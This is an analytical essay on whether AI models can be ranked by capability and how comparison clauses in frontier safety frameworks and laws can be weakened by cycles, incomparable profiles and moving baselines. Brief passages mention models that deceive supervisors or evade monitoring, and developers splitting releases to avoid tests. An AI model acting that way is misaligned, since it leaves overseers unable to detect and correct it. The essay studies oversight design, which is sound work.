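The theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. It does not show that capability has no order, or that any particular table of results contains a cycle. An evaluator needs to handle only the combinations that occur, and if abilities are closely related, many of the troublesome combinations will never occur. Gordienko and colleagues also note that the theorem does not apply directly to a benchmark.

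Arrow's theorem also covers only rules that ignore the size of differences. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, so his rules use only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen later extended the framework to allow information about strength of preference, and with enough of it an order becomes possible. Benchmarks do report the size of differences, but someone still has to decide how many chess points are worth one big blind at poker, the same difficulty Arrow saw in comparing two people. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) observes that established benchmarking schemes usually aim for a single overall ranking despite the theorem, which in practice means giving up one of its conditions, often without saying which.

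### Choosing weights

The most direct way to get an order is to put every ability on a common scale, choose weights and add up the weighted scores. This assumes that the scales are comparable and that the weights suit the purpose. In the example above, equal weights give all three models the same total, while weights of 50%, 30% and 20% put them in the order A, B, C. Reversing the weights gives the order B, C, A.

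With positive weights, a dominated model can never come first, but an undominated model may also never come first. Suppose one model scores 10 and 0 on two abilities, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but no choice of weights puts the third first, so an evaluator who considers only weighted sums will never select it.

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. Sen defended incomplete orderings on this basis, arguing that we can keep the comparisons on which all reasonable weightings agree and leave the others open. If we put each game in Game Arena on a scale from 0 for the worst of the eight models to 1 for the best, and require only that each game gets at least a fifth of the weight, every permitted weighting agrees on 21 of the 28 pairs, up from 12 under dominance. The three leading models are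 still unranked against one another. The result depends on the scale, and GPT-5 mini's heavy losses in poker stretch the scale for that game.

### Treating tasks as voters

Voting rules avoid the need for a common scale because they use only the order of the models on each task. Lanctot and colleagues propose evaluating AI systems this way and list properties that an evaluator might want:

- If one model beats every other by majority, it comes first.
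- Adding near-copies of a model does not change the result.
- If two separate sets of tasks pick the same winner, so do the two sets together.

No ordinary voting rule has both the first and the third property. Lanctot and colleagues favour a method called maximal lotteries, which has all three because it returns probabilities instead of always naming one winner. The method finds the mix of models that no other mix beats by majority. A model that beats all the others gets a probability of 100%, and in the A, B and C example each model gets a third.

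Voting counts each task once unless the evaluator gives it more votes, so the choice of tasks implicitly sets the weights. It also counts a narrow lead as much as an enormous one. Reasonable rules can also give different results. The table below applies several methods to Game Arena's scores. The second row replaces ordinary chess with the version played from set openings.

| Method | Leading models, in order |
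|---|---|
| Majority of games | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 |
| Majority, with chess from set openings | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
| Average rank | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Equal weights on 0-to-1 scales | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 |
| Nash averaging | Three-way tie |

The three leaders are the only models that no other model dominates, and each comes first or ties for first under at least one method. All five methods put the rest in the same order: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini. This agreement is informative because dominance alone leaves several pairs of these models unranked.

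### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, the method in the last row, calculates the weights from the data. Balduzzi and colleagues designed it so that adding redundant tests or copies of a system would not distort the result. It uses a game in which one player picks a model to get a high score and the other picks a task to get a low one. The second player's mix of tasks at equilibrium gives the weights, and each model's rating is its average score on that mix. For Game Arena, the mix is 39% poker, 34% chess and 27% Werewolf.

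This method gives weight to tasks on which the best models do badly, as an adversary would, so it still reflects a point of view, even though it looks more objective than choosing weights by hand. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players of 54 Atari video games, the human player tied for first place. They suggest that programs had appeared better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suit programs.

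Lanctot and colleagues found a drawback of Nash averaging on AgentBench, a 2023 test of language models on eight tasks. GPT-4 came first on seven of them, but the method put 86.5% of the weight on the eighth, web shopping, and the rest on one other task, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo. Nash averaging also needs comparable scales, and its results can depend on which models are included. For example, removing GPT-5 mini from the Game Arena calculation cuts poker's weight from 39% to 25%, because that model's losses no longer set the bottom of the scale.

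For head-to-head results, both players pick a system, and each system's rating is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix. If one system beats all the others, the mix is that system alone. If three systems form a cycle, all three get the same rating, and adding a copy of one of them doesn't change the ratings. But a small change in one result can change the ratings sharply. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 82% of the time, while C beats A 50.5% of the time, so all three tie. If A instead beats C 50.5% of the time, A comes first, C is just behind it and B is a distant last, although B's own results have not changed.

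Game Arena's official Werewolf rating is also based on an equilibrium, but of a different kind. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose one that spreads weight over as many models and roles as possible, because a Nash equilibrium might have concentrated its weight on a single role, making the rating sensitive to noise in that role's results.

Nash averaging gives KataGo, the adversary and a novice the same rating. This correctly reflects that each can lose to another member of the group, but as a measure of ability at Go, it rates a beginner as equal to a program that beats professionals.

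## Why "about as capable as" does not carry along a chain

If capability were a single quantity that evaluators could measure perfectly, "more capable than" would be a complete and transitive order. "About as capable as" would still not be transitive, because people who use the phrase ignore small differences, and small differences add up. If models within 5 points of each other count as similar, a model at 150 is similar to one at 154, and the model at 154 is similar to one at 158, but the models at 150 and 158 are not similar.

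Safety rules often depend on similarity of this sort. A rule may excuse a developer that has tested one model thoroughly from repeating the work for a slightly better one, if the two are close enough. A talk on the European Union's rules, *The EU Code of Practice*, describes one such provision, under which a developer that shows its largest model to be safe has much less to do for the smaller models in the family. This provision compares each smaller model directly with the tested one. Problems arise when the comparisons form a chain, with each model compared only with the one before it.

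### Luce's cups of coffee

Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. The psychologist Luce (1956) dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* because people cannot tell very close quantities apart.

*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is given 401 cups. The first has one cube of sugar, and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The person will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will prefer the first to the last.

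Luce called the resulting kind of ordering a semiorder. In its simplest form, each item has a value u, and there is one fixed margin δ:

A counts as above B only if u(A) > u(B) + δ

Two items are similar if neither counts as above the other. "Above" is still transitive, because if A exceeds B by more than the margin and B exceeds C by more than the margin, A exceeds C by more than twice the margin. So no cycle can form on a single ability. (The loop of dominance in the previous section needed three abilities.)

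If model A is clearly above model B, a model similar to A may still not be clearly above B. Suppose the margin is 5, A scores 156 and B scores 150. A model that scores 153 is similar to A, but it is not above B because they differ by only 3.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for any finite set of items, some values and a margin reproduce an ordering exactly when it meets three conditions:

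- Nothing is above itself.
- If A is above B and C is above D, then A is above D or C is above B.
- If A is above B and B is above C, then any other item is below A or above C.

The last condition holds because A and C are more than two margins apart, so nothing can be within one margin of both.

In a semiorder, a difference too small to notice directly can sometimes be inferred from comparisons with a third item. Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference only when it exceeds half a cube, which is 50 steps. Cups 0 and 1 taste the same, but cup 51 tastes sweeter than cup 0 and the same as cup 1, so cup 1 must contain more sugar than cup 0. A patient and perfectly consistent drinker could put all 401 cups in order this way without tasting a difference between neighbours.

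### "No significant difference" is not transitive either

Evaluators rarely use a fixed margin. They more often treat two models as equal because the data cannot separate them, and this kind of equality fails to carry along a chain in the same way. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give these chess ratings with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Rating | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 |
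| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1,018 |
| o3 | 1,009 | 928–1,107 |

The intervals of Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 overlap, as do those of GPT-5.2 and o3, but those of Grok 4 and o3 do not. If overlap meant equal capability, GPT-5.2 would be equal to both Grok 4 and o3, even though those two differ from each other.

Overlap is only a rough test, however. Two intervals that each extend 85 points either side of the rating overlap until the ratings are 170 points apart, but independent errors partly cancel, so a gap of about 120 points is already significant at the usual 5% level. Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 are 160 points apart, so a direct test would probably separate them. The intervals also overstate the uncertainty in the gaps because of how the chess scale is fixed. DeepSeek V3.2 always has a rating of zero, so any error in measuring it shifts all the other ratings together, which widens their intervals without making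 the gaps between them less certain. On a direct test, then, GPT-5.2 and o3 would probably be indistinguishable and both would be above Grok 4, which is a transitive result.

The poker results of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are a better example. The table compares each gap in winnings, in big blinds per 100 hands, with the gap needed for statistical significance if the errors are independent.

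| Pair | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 4.8 | About 9.2 |
| Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash | 7.3 | About 9.2 |
| Opus and Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | About 8.5 |

Only Opus and Gemini 3 Flash differ significantly, so the better test also gives an intransitive result here. We cannot infer that Opus is above Sonnet from the fact that only Opus is clearly above Gemini 3 Flash. That kind of inference worked for the coffee cups because the drinker had a sharp and constant margin, but in poker a slightly different run of cards could have put Sonnet significantly above Gemini 3 Flash as well.

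A long chain can hide a large improvement. Suppose a developer releases ten updates, and each wins 52% of its games against the version before. In a match of 100 games, an update needs 61 wins for a significant result, which happens about 4% of the time, so there is a 63% chance that none of the ten matches shows a significant improvement. But if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the tenth update beats the original version 69% of the time, and a single 100-game match between them has about a 97% chance of showing a significant improvement. This is the reverse of the self-play example in the section on games, where the measured gains added up to hundreds of points without any real progress.

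More games would shrink a margin based on noise, but not one that someone chose because smaller differences don't matter. A margin based on noise also varies from model to model. For example, three well-tested models might score 144, 150 and 156, each with an uncertainty of 2 points either way, while a barely tested fourth model scores 150 with an uncertainty of 10. The first three are clearly in order, but the fourth is not significantly different from any of them, which violates the third condition above. If a rule requires new safety tests only after a significant improvement, then the less a developer has measured a model, the more easily it counts as no better than the last one.

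### Moving and fixed baselines

Suppose a rule requires a developer to run a full set of safety tests whenever a new model scores more than 5 points higher than an earlier one on a capability index. The developer has fully tested a model that scores 150. It then releases five more models, each scoring 4 points higher than the one before, and the scores are exact.

| Release | Score | Rise since the last release | Rise since the last fully tested model |
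|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 158 | 4 | 8 (full tests) |
| 3 | 162 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 166 | 4 | 8 (full tests) |
| 5 | 170 | 4 | 4 |

If the rule compares each new model with the last release, the baseline moves every time and full tests are never required, even though capability has risen by 20 points. That is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. If the rule uses the last fully tested model instead, the baseline moves only after full tests, which are required at the second and fourth releases.

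If the developer runs the tests before release, the fixed baseline ensures that no released model is more than 5 points above a fully tested one. Under the moving baseline, that gap can grow by up to 5 points with each release, without limit.

This can happen without anyone trying to avoid the tests. The best index score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a developer that keeps pace and releases a model every two months will improve by about 2.5 points each time. A developer that wanted to avoid the tests could split one large improvement into several small releases. If each release is compared with a fixed baseline, splitting delays the tests only until the total improvement passes 5 points.

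The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a thought experiment by Warren Quinn with the same structure. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and each step up causes a negligible increase in pain. Once a week, the wearer may advance the dial by one step and receive $10,000, but may never turn it back. Each step looks worth taking, yet the wearer can end up in so much pain that they would give back all the money to return to 0. The wearer sees a reason to stop only by comparing the current setting with 0 rather than with the previous one. Successive model releases could follow the same pattern if each brings a definite benefit and only a slight increase in risk, and if a developer cannot easily withdraw a model once people have it.

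Real scores are noisy, which makes the difference between the two baselines less sharp. Epoch AI's intervals often extend about 3 points either side of a model's score. If the errors are independent, a release that is really 4 points better than the last one has about a one in three chance of appearing more than 5 points better. So the moving baseline would probably still trigger some full tests by chance. Under the fixed baseline, the second release's real rise of 8 points would trigger them about 92% of the time.

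Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, compared each model with a fixed baseline, the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. One of its triggers was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in method. If the limit were measured from the previous release instead, two successive models that each tripled effective compute would both stay under it, even though the second would have nine times the effective compute of the original baseline.

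The last fully tested model can still be the wrong baseline when a developer sells models of several sizes. Suppose the developer fully tests a large model that scores 158, then a small one that scores 145. A new model that scores 152 is 7 points above the small one, so it triggers another round of full testing, even though the developer has already tested a stronger model. On a single scale, the developer can avoid this unnecessary round by using the highest-scoring fully tested model as the baseline. Choosing a baseline is harder when there are several abilities to compare, because the small model might have a dangerous skill that the large one lacks.

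### Does a calendar solve the problem?

Developers retest on a schedule anyway, which largely contains this problem. If they run full tests every six months, a moving baseline cannot let capability drift for longer than that. But the protection comes from the schedule, and comparing each model with the last release adds very little.

A calendar also limits the time between tests but not how much capability can rise in that time. At 15 points a year, capability rises 7.5 points between six-monthly tests, and if progress doubles in speed, it rises 15. A fixed 5-point trigger would require a test about every four months at the present pace and about every two months at double the pace. A calendar therefore allows the largest gains between tests when AI is improving fastest, which is when late tests would probably do the most harm.

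A calendar trigger catches improvements that an index misses, such as a new skill that few benchmarks measure, which is a good reason to have both. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a calendar-based second trigger, which applied once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The company measured these in calendar time because it had no precise way to estimate their effect.

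A scheduled review may involve no new tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework under which staff periodically review risk assessments but repeat them only in certain circumstances, such as when components are "significantly modified". If staff judge each modification against the previous version, a series of small changes could add up to a very different system without any of them counting as significant.

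### The cost of testing too often

According to the same framework, thorough stress-testing of frontier models can take a large amount of processing power, and specialists have to design the tests and interpret the results. A developer could avoid the baseline problem by fully testing every release, but in the example above that would mean five rounds of tests where the fixed baseline requires two. If scores are exact and never fall, the total rise in capability limits how many rounds the fixed baseline can require, however many releases the developer makes. With a 5-point margin, a 20-point rise can trigger at most three rounds.

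A narrower margin would catch improvements sooner, but it would also flag more releases that had not improved. With the same uncertainty of 3 points either side of each score, a release with no real improvement would exceed a 5-point margin about 1% of the time and a 2-point margin about 18% of the time. Requiring a developer instead to test unless it can show that the rise is below 5 points would remove the reward for measuring badly. But at that level of uncertainty, the measured rise would have to be less than about 0.8 points to show this at the usual 95% confidence, so almost every real improvement would lead to full tests. A developer could avoid some of these tests by measuring the index more precisely, which probably costs less than a full round of safety tests.

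Another way to save work is to use a single analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for each release, an option that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions in its recommendations for the industry. Whether this is safe depends on how a model qualifies for the category. If the analysis covers everything up to a stated level of capability, the category has a fixed upper limit. But if a new release qualifies because it resembles the most recent member, the category can drift upwards in small steps, like the moving baseline.

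## Where safety frameworks compare one model with another

A comparison clause is a safety rule under which a model is measured against other models rather than a fixed standard. To apply one, someone has to decide which of two models is more capable, riskier or better protected. In the frameworks and laws that developers face in late 2026, the thresholds that trigger the strongest safeguards are mostly fixed. Comparison clauses mostly determine smaller matters, such as when a model needs a new assessment, how much work that takes, and what a developer may do if a rival is less careful.

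### Thresholds that need no ranking

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May, sets its "High" threshold where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its first threshold for such weapons where a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm.

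An evaluator can apply any of these to one model on its own, for example by giving a task to two groups of novices, only one of which can use the model. The result does not depend on how the model compares with other models, so cycles and incomparable profiles cannot affect it.

Anthropic and OpenAI mention other AI systems when they define how much help from a model counts, but only systems from a fixed date. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, concerns a well-funded team that could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and that would have needed the specialist if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

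The fixed date matters because reductions add up across generations. Suppose a dangerous task takes a team 60 days without AI, and each new generation of models cuts the time by a fifth. After four generations, the task takes about 25 days. The latest model has cut the time by more than half compared with the tools of 2023, but by only a fifth compared with the previous generation.

Even a fixed threshold, which doesn't compare models with each other, can be vague, and if nobody has said where the line is, each modest improvement can look too small to have crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each new system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), raises this problem about Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. In one exercise on Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from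 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold but asks what higher number would have crossed it. He worries about small steps ("The frog continues to boil") and doubts that these tests will catch a sudden change in advance.

When a fixed threshold uses one ability to stand in for another, it can also depend on which ability becomes dangerous first. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, hacking is the only category in that framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The safeguards would therefore come too late for a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its supervisors. Anthropic likewise tests for automated AI research as an early sign that models could automate research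 in fields such as weapons or energy. METR, which reviews some of Anthropic's risk assessments, thinks this is probably right, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* asks for an explicit argument that AI research will become dangerous first.

### The comparison clauses

The remaining rules compare a model with another model, or one developer's safeguards with another's. The table lists the main ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. The last column shows what would change each rule's baseline, because small steps can add up unnoticed only if the baseline changes.

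| Rule | Key words | Compared with | What moves the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: extra risk analysis of a public release | "significantly more capable" | All models with a public risk analysis | Publishing another analysis |
| Anthropic: sabotage risk reports | "clearly exceeding" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing |
| OpenAI: which systems to assess | "substantial increase in the capability frontier" | OpenAI's best existing systems | Each advance |
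| OpenAI: monitoring of training and tests | At least as capable | GPT-6 Astra | Nothing |
| EU Code: lighter duties | "similarly safe or safer" | A "safe reference model" | A full assessment of another model |
| EU Code: exemption from security duties | Inferior capabilities | Any one downloadable model | Release of a stronger downloadable model |
| SB 53: new transparency report | "substantially modified" | An existing model | The developer's own criteria |
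| OpenAI: adjusting its requirements | "without comparable safeguards" | A rival's safeguards | A rival's release |

### When a new model needs a new analysis

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other public document.

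The word "all" weakens this trigger when models can't be ranked in a single order. If a new model is clearly ahead of nine analysed models but incomparable with the tenth, it is not more capable than all of them, and the policy does not require an analysis. A cycle would have the same effect, because each model in it loses to another. Both failures are hypothetical, and Anthropic, which makes the judgement itself, could publish an analysis anyway. But the wording does not require Anthropic to check separately for a new dangerous skill.

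Anthropic compares risks instead for models it uses only internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model already analysed. A model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at sabotage would fall under this rule if Anthropic noticed the skill. The rule does not mention chemical or biological weapons.

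Anthropic has also widened the baseline. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the trigger as a comparison with the models in the last Risk Report. The July version adds any model that Anthropic has analysed publicly. Claude Opus 4.7 came out shortly after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the last Risk Report. The trigger therefore applied, and the Opus 4.7 system card included the required discussion. Under the July wording, the trigger would not have applied, because the baseline would have included Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 was not more capable than that model.

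The newer baseline also leaves some room for capability to rise in small steps without setting off the trigger. Suppose a system card clears a model in one paragraph because it is only slightly stronger than the previous model. That paragraph is a public analysis, so the model could join the baseline, and the next release would then have to be significantly better than this one to set off the trigger. The policy sets no minimum depth for such an analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every public model, whether or not it set off the trigger, but how much capability can rise between reports depends on how fast models are improving.

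A baseline that names a specific model stays fixed. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI likewise said that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

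A rule that names a specific model still faces the problem of incomparable profiles. A model could be far better than GPT-6 Astra at evading supervision but worse at mathematics and coding, which would put it neither above nor below Astra. Read literally, OpenAI's rule would leave such a model unmonitored, even though the monitoring exists to catch that kind of evasion. A model may also start a training run below Astra's level and finish above it. Waiting for it to reach that level would leave part of the run unmonitored, so the rule is safest if OpenAI applies it to what a run might produce.

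OpenAI's main rule on which systems to assess is less exposed to these problems because it refers to a fixed capability threshold. The Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. It gives a "substantial increase in the capability frontier" as one of several examples, along with small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. A tiny update to a model just below a threshold would therefore qualify, even though it is not a substantial increase. This only works if OpenAI recognises that the model is close to the threshold.

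### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for such a model.

The Code starts by restricting what can serve as the reference. The reference model must either have come to market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full process of risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model, including its abilities and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet four conditions:

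- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model's scores on suitable quick benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the two models, in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk.
- The developer has no other reason to think that the new model is riskier.

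The condition on benchmark scores is a test of dominance, so a model that scores much lower than the reference on nine benchmarks but clearly higher on the tenth fails it. A model with such an incomparable profile gets no exemption from the full set of duties. The comparison covers one kind of risk at a time, so nobody has to weigh skill at hacking against knowledge of biology. If a developer knows little about the reference model, perhaps because another company built it, the Code requires an additional safety margin.

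Small steps are also hard to exploit here. A model that exceeds the reference by a negligible margin can qualify for lighter duties, but it cannot become a reference itself because it skipped the full process, so the next model has to be compared with the original reference. Dominance with a margin can form a loop, as an earlier section showed, but a loop would do little harm here for the same reason. The weakest points are the older models that may serve as references without having gone through the Code's process, and any dangerous skill that the quick benchmarks do not measure. The other three conditions are partly meant to cover unmeasured skills, but they rely on the developer to foresee the problem.

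The Code is less careful about security. Signatories must protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the exemption does not require the downloadable model to be better at everything, or require signatories to compare the models on each risk separately. Suppose a company's model has a lower average score than a free model but is much better at designing proteins. The company could leave this valuable and dangerous model unprotected if "inferior" means having a lower average score, but not if it means being worse at everything. The Code does not specify which meaning applies, so this could happen, though there is no known case of it.

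The AI Act defines a model with systemic risk as one whose capabilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard rises as the leading models improve, so a model that met it two years ago could stop meeting it without becoming any safer. If several leading models can't be ranked against one another, it is also unclear which of them a model has to match. The Act guards against both problems with a fixed rule, under which a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

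### California and New York

SB 53 depends very little on comparisons between models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk by the scale of possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident.

Only the clause on updates resembles a comparison. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore choose to compare each update only with the one before, and ten small updates might never require a report even if together they had transformed the model.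 This failure is hypothetical, and the law's only protection against it is that outsiders can read the criteria and object.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it closely follows the California law. Both laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, not on how they rank against other models. Neither law relaxes a developer's duties when a rival releases a riskier model.

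### Rules that depend on rivals

Developers worry that strict safeguards could make them lose customers to a less careful competitor. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it added a clause saying it may change its own requirements if a rival developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

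This clause hardly depends on ranking models. Whether a rival's system is high-risk depends on a fixed standard, and the comparison is between safeguards. But safeguards can be incomparable too. If the rival guards its model well against theft but barely filters dangerous requests, and OpenAI does the opposite, neither is plainly more protective, and the clause does not explain how to compare them.

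Small steps could also weaken OpenAI's third condition, about overall risk. If successive rivals release systems with slightly weaker safeguards and OpenAI relaxes its own requirements a little each time, each change might add no meaningful risk compared with the previous requirements, while the whole series adds a good deal. Comparing every change with the original requirements would prevent this, but the condition does not specify the baseline. OpenAI would have to acknowledge each change publicly, which would at least make the series visible. It must also stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far it can relax its requirements, but that limit depends on the least careful developer.

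Anthropic has gone further in making its own conduct depend on what other developers do. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might end up leading the field.

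The policy covers marginal risk, which is how much Anthropic's models add to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision.

Three hypothetical developers have models that pose different levels of danger from hacking, biological weapons and manipulation. If no model is more dangerous than another in all three areas, each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the next developer's, in a circle.

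| Developer | Hacking | Biological weapons | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Medium | Low |
| B | Medium | Low | High |
| C | Low | High | Medium |

C can point out that B's model is more dangerous in two of the three areas. B can make the same argument about A, and A can make it about C. All three statements are true, and no developer concludes that it should be the one to stop. Anthropic's policy has a good safeguard against this reasoning. The company must also estimate the absolute risk for each threat separately and acknowledge significant risks even where its own contribution is small. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report.

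Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will at least match their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match any single safeguard of a competitor's that is clearly better and no more costly, though it won't necessarily delay development to do so.

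"Highly capable" here means crossing Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so most of the first commitment requires no ranking. However, the commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead", which is a comparison. The second commitment requires ranking whole sets of safeguards, so it has the same problem as OpenAI's clause. The third avoids most of this problem by comparing one safeguard at a time.

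Anthropic's two promises to delay also leave a larger gap, unrelated to cycles. Neither applies when a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind, because one requires Anthropic to be clearly in the lead and the other requires all its competitors to have strong safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it may also pause in other circumstances. It has since held back models without citing one of these scenarios. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

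### Anthropic's index and the case of Opus 4.7

Anthropic began publishing its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in the system card for Mythos Preview. The index combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public data to the internal data, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The index is also less precise for the most capable models, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model like Mythos Preview.

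The index is meant to detect whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic takes the highest score for each model, leaves out models that do not raise the company's previous best, and fits two straight lines to the remaining points, one for the earlier period and one for the later. The ratio of the two slopes shows how much faster scores are rising. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began.

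The system card for Opus 4.7 says the model "does not advance the capability frontier", because Mythos Preview came out earlier and scores higher. This is unobjectionable as a statement about the calculation, since the method uses only record scores and Opus 4.7 therefore has no effect on the slope. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the trend up to Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At the trend's 13.6 points a year, those leads equal less than a month and about five months of progress.

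But the comparison also supports a conclusion about risk. Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in capability and concluded that it did not change the earlier assessment of automated research. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold for automated AI research.
2. Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview.
3. Therefore Opus 4.7 does not cross the threshold.

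The review *Opus 4.7 Part 1* accepts this inference, and the conclusion is probably correct in this case, but it does not follow from the index scores alone. The second premise must mean that Opus 4.7 is no better than Mythos Preview at any ability relevant to the threshold, and a lower average doesn't establish that. "Frontier" can refer to the highest score or to the group of models that no other model dominates. A model with a lower score can still extend the frontier in the second sense if it is the best at one important task.

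Anthropic's own results include such profiles. Mythos Preview is "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, yet it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a test of evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The next table gives results on several tests of AI research. Lower is better for forecasting error, and higher is better for the rest.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
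|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting error | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up model training | 16.53× | 34× | 51.91× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Writing a compiler | 69.37% | 65.83% | 77.2% |
| Internal research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Mythos Preview dominates both older models on these five tests, so the inference from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 looks sound for this kind of work. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are incomparable, though their differences on forecasting and the compiler are small enough that they could be noise. A table like this, with Opus 4.7 included, would support the inference much better than one index score per model. Anthropic no longer bases its decision on these tests, because recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish them from a model at the threshold.

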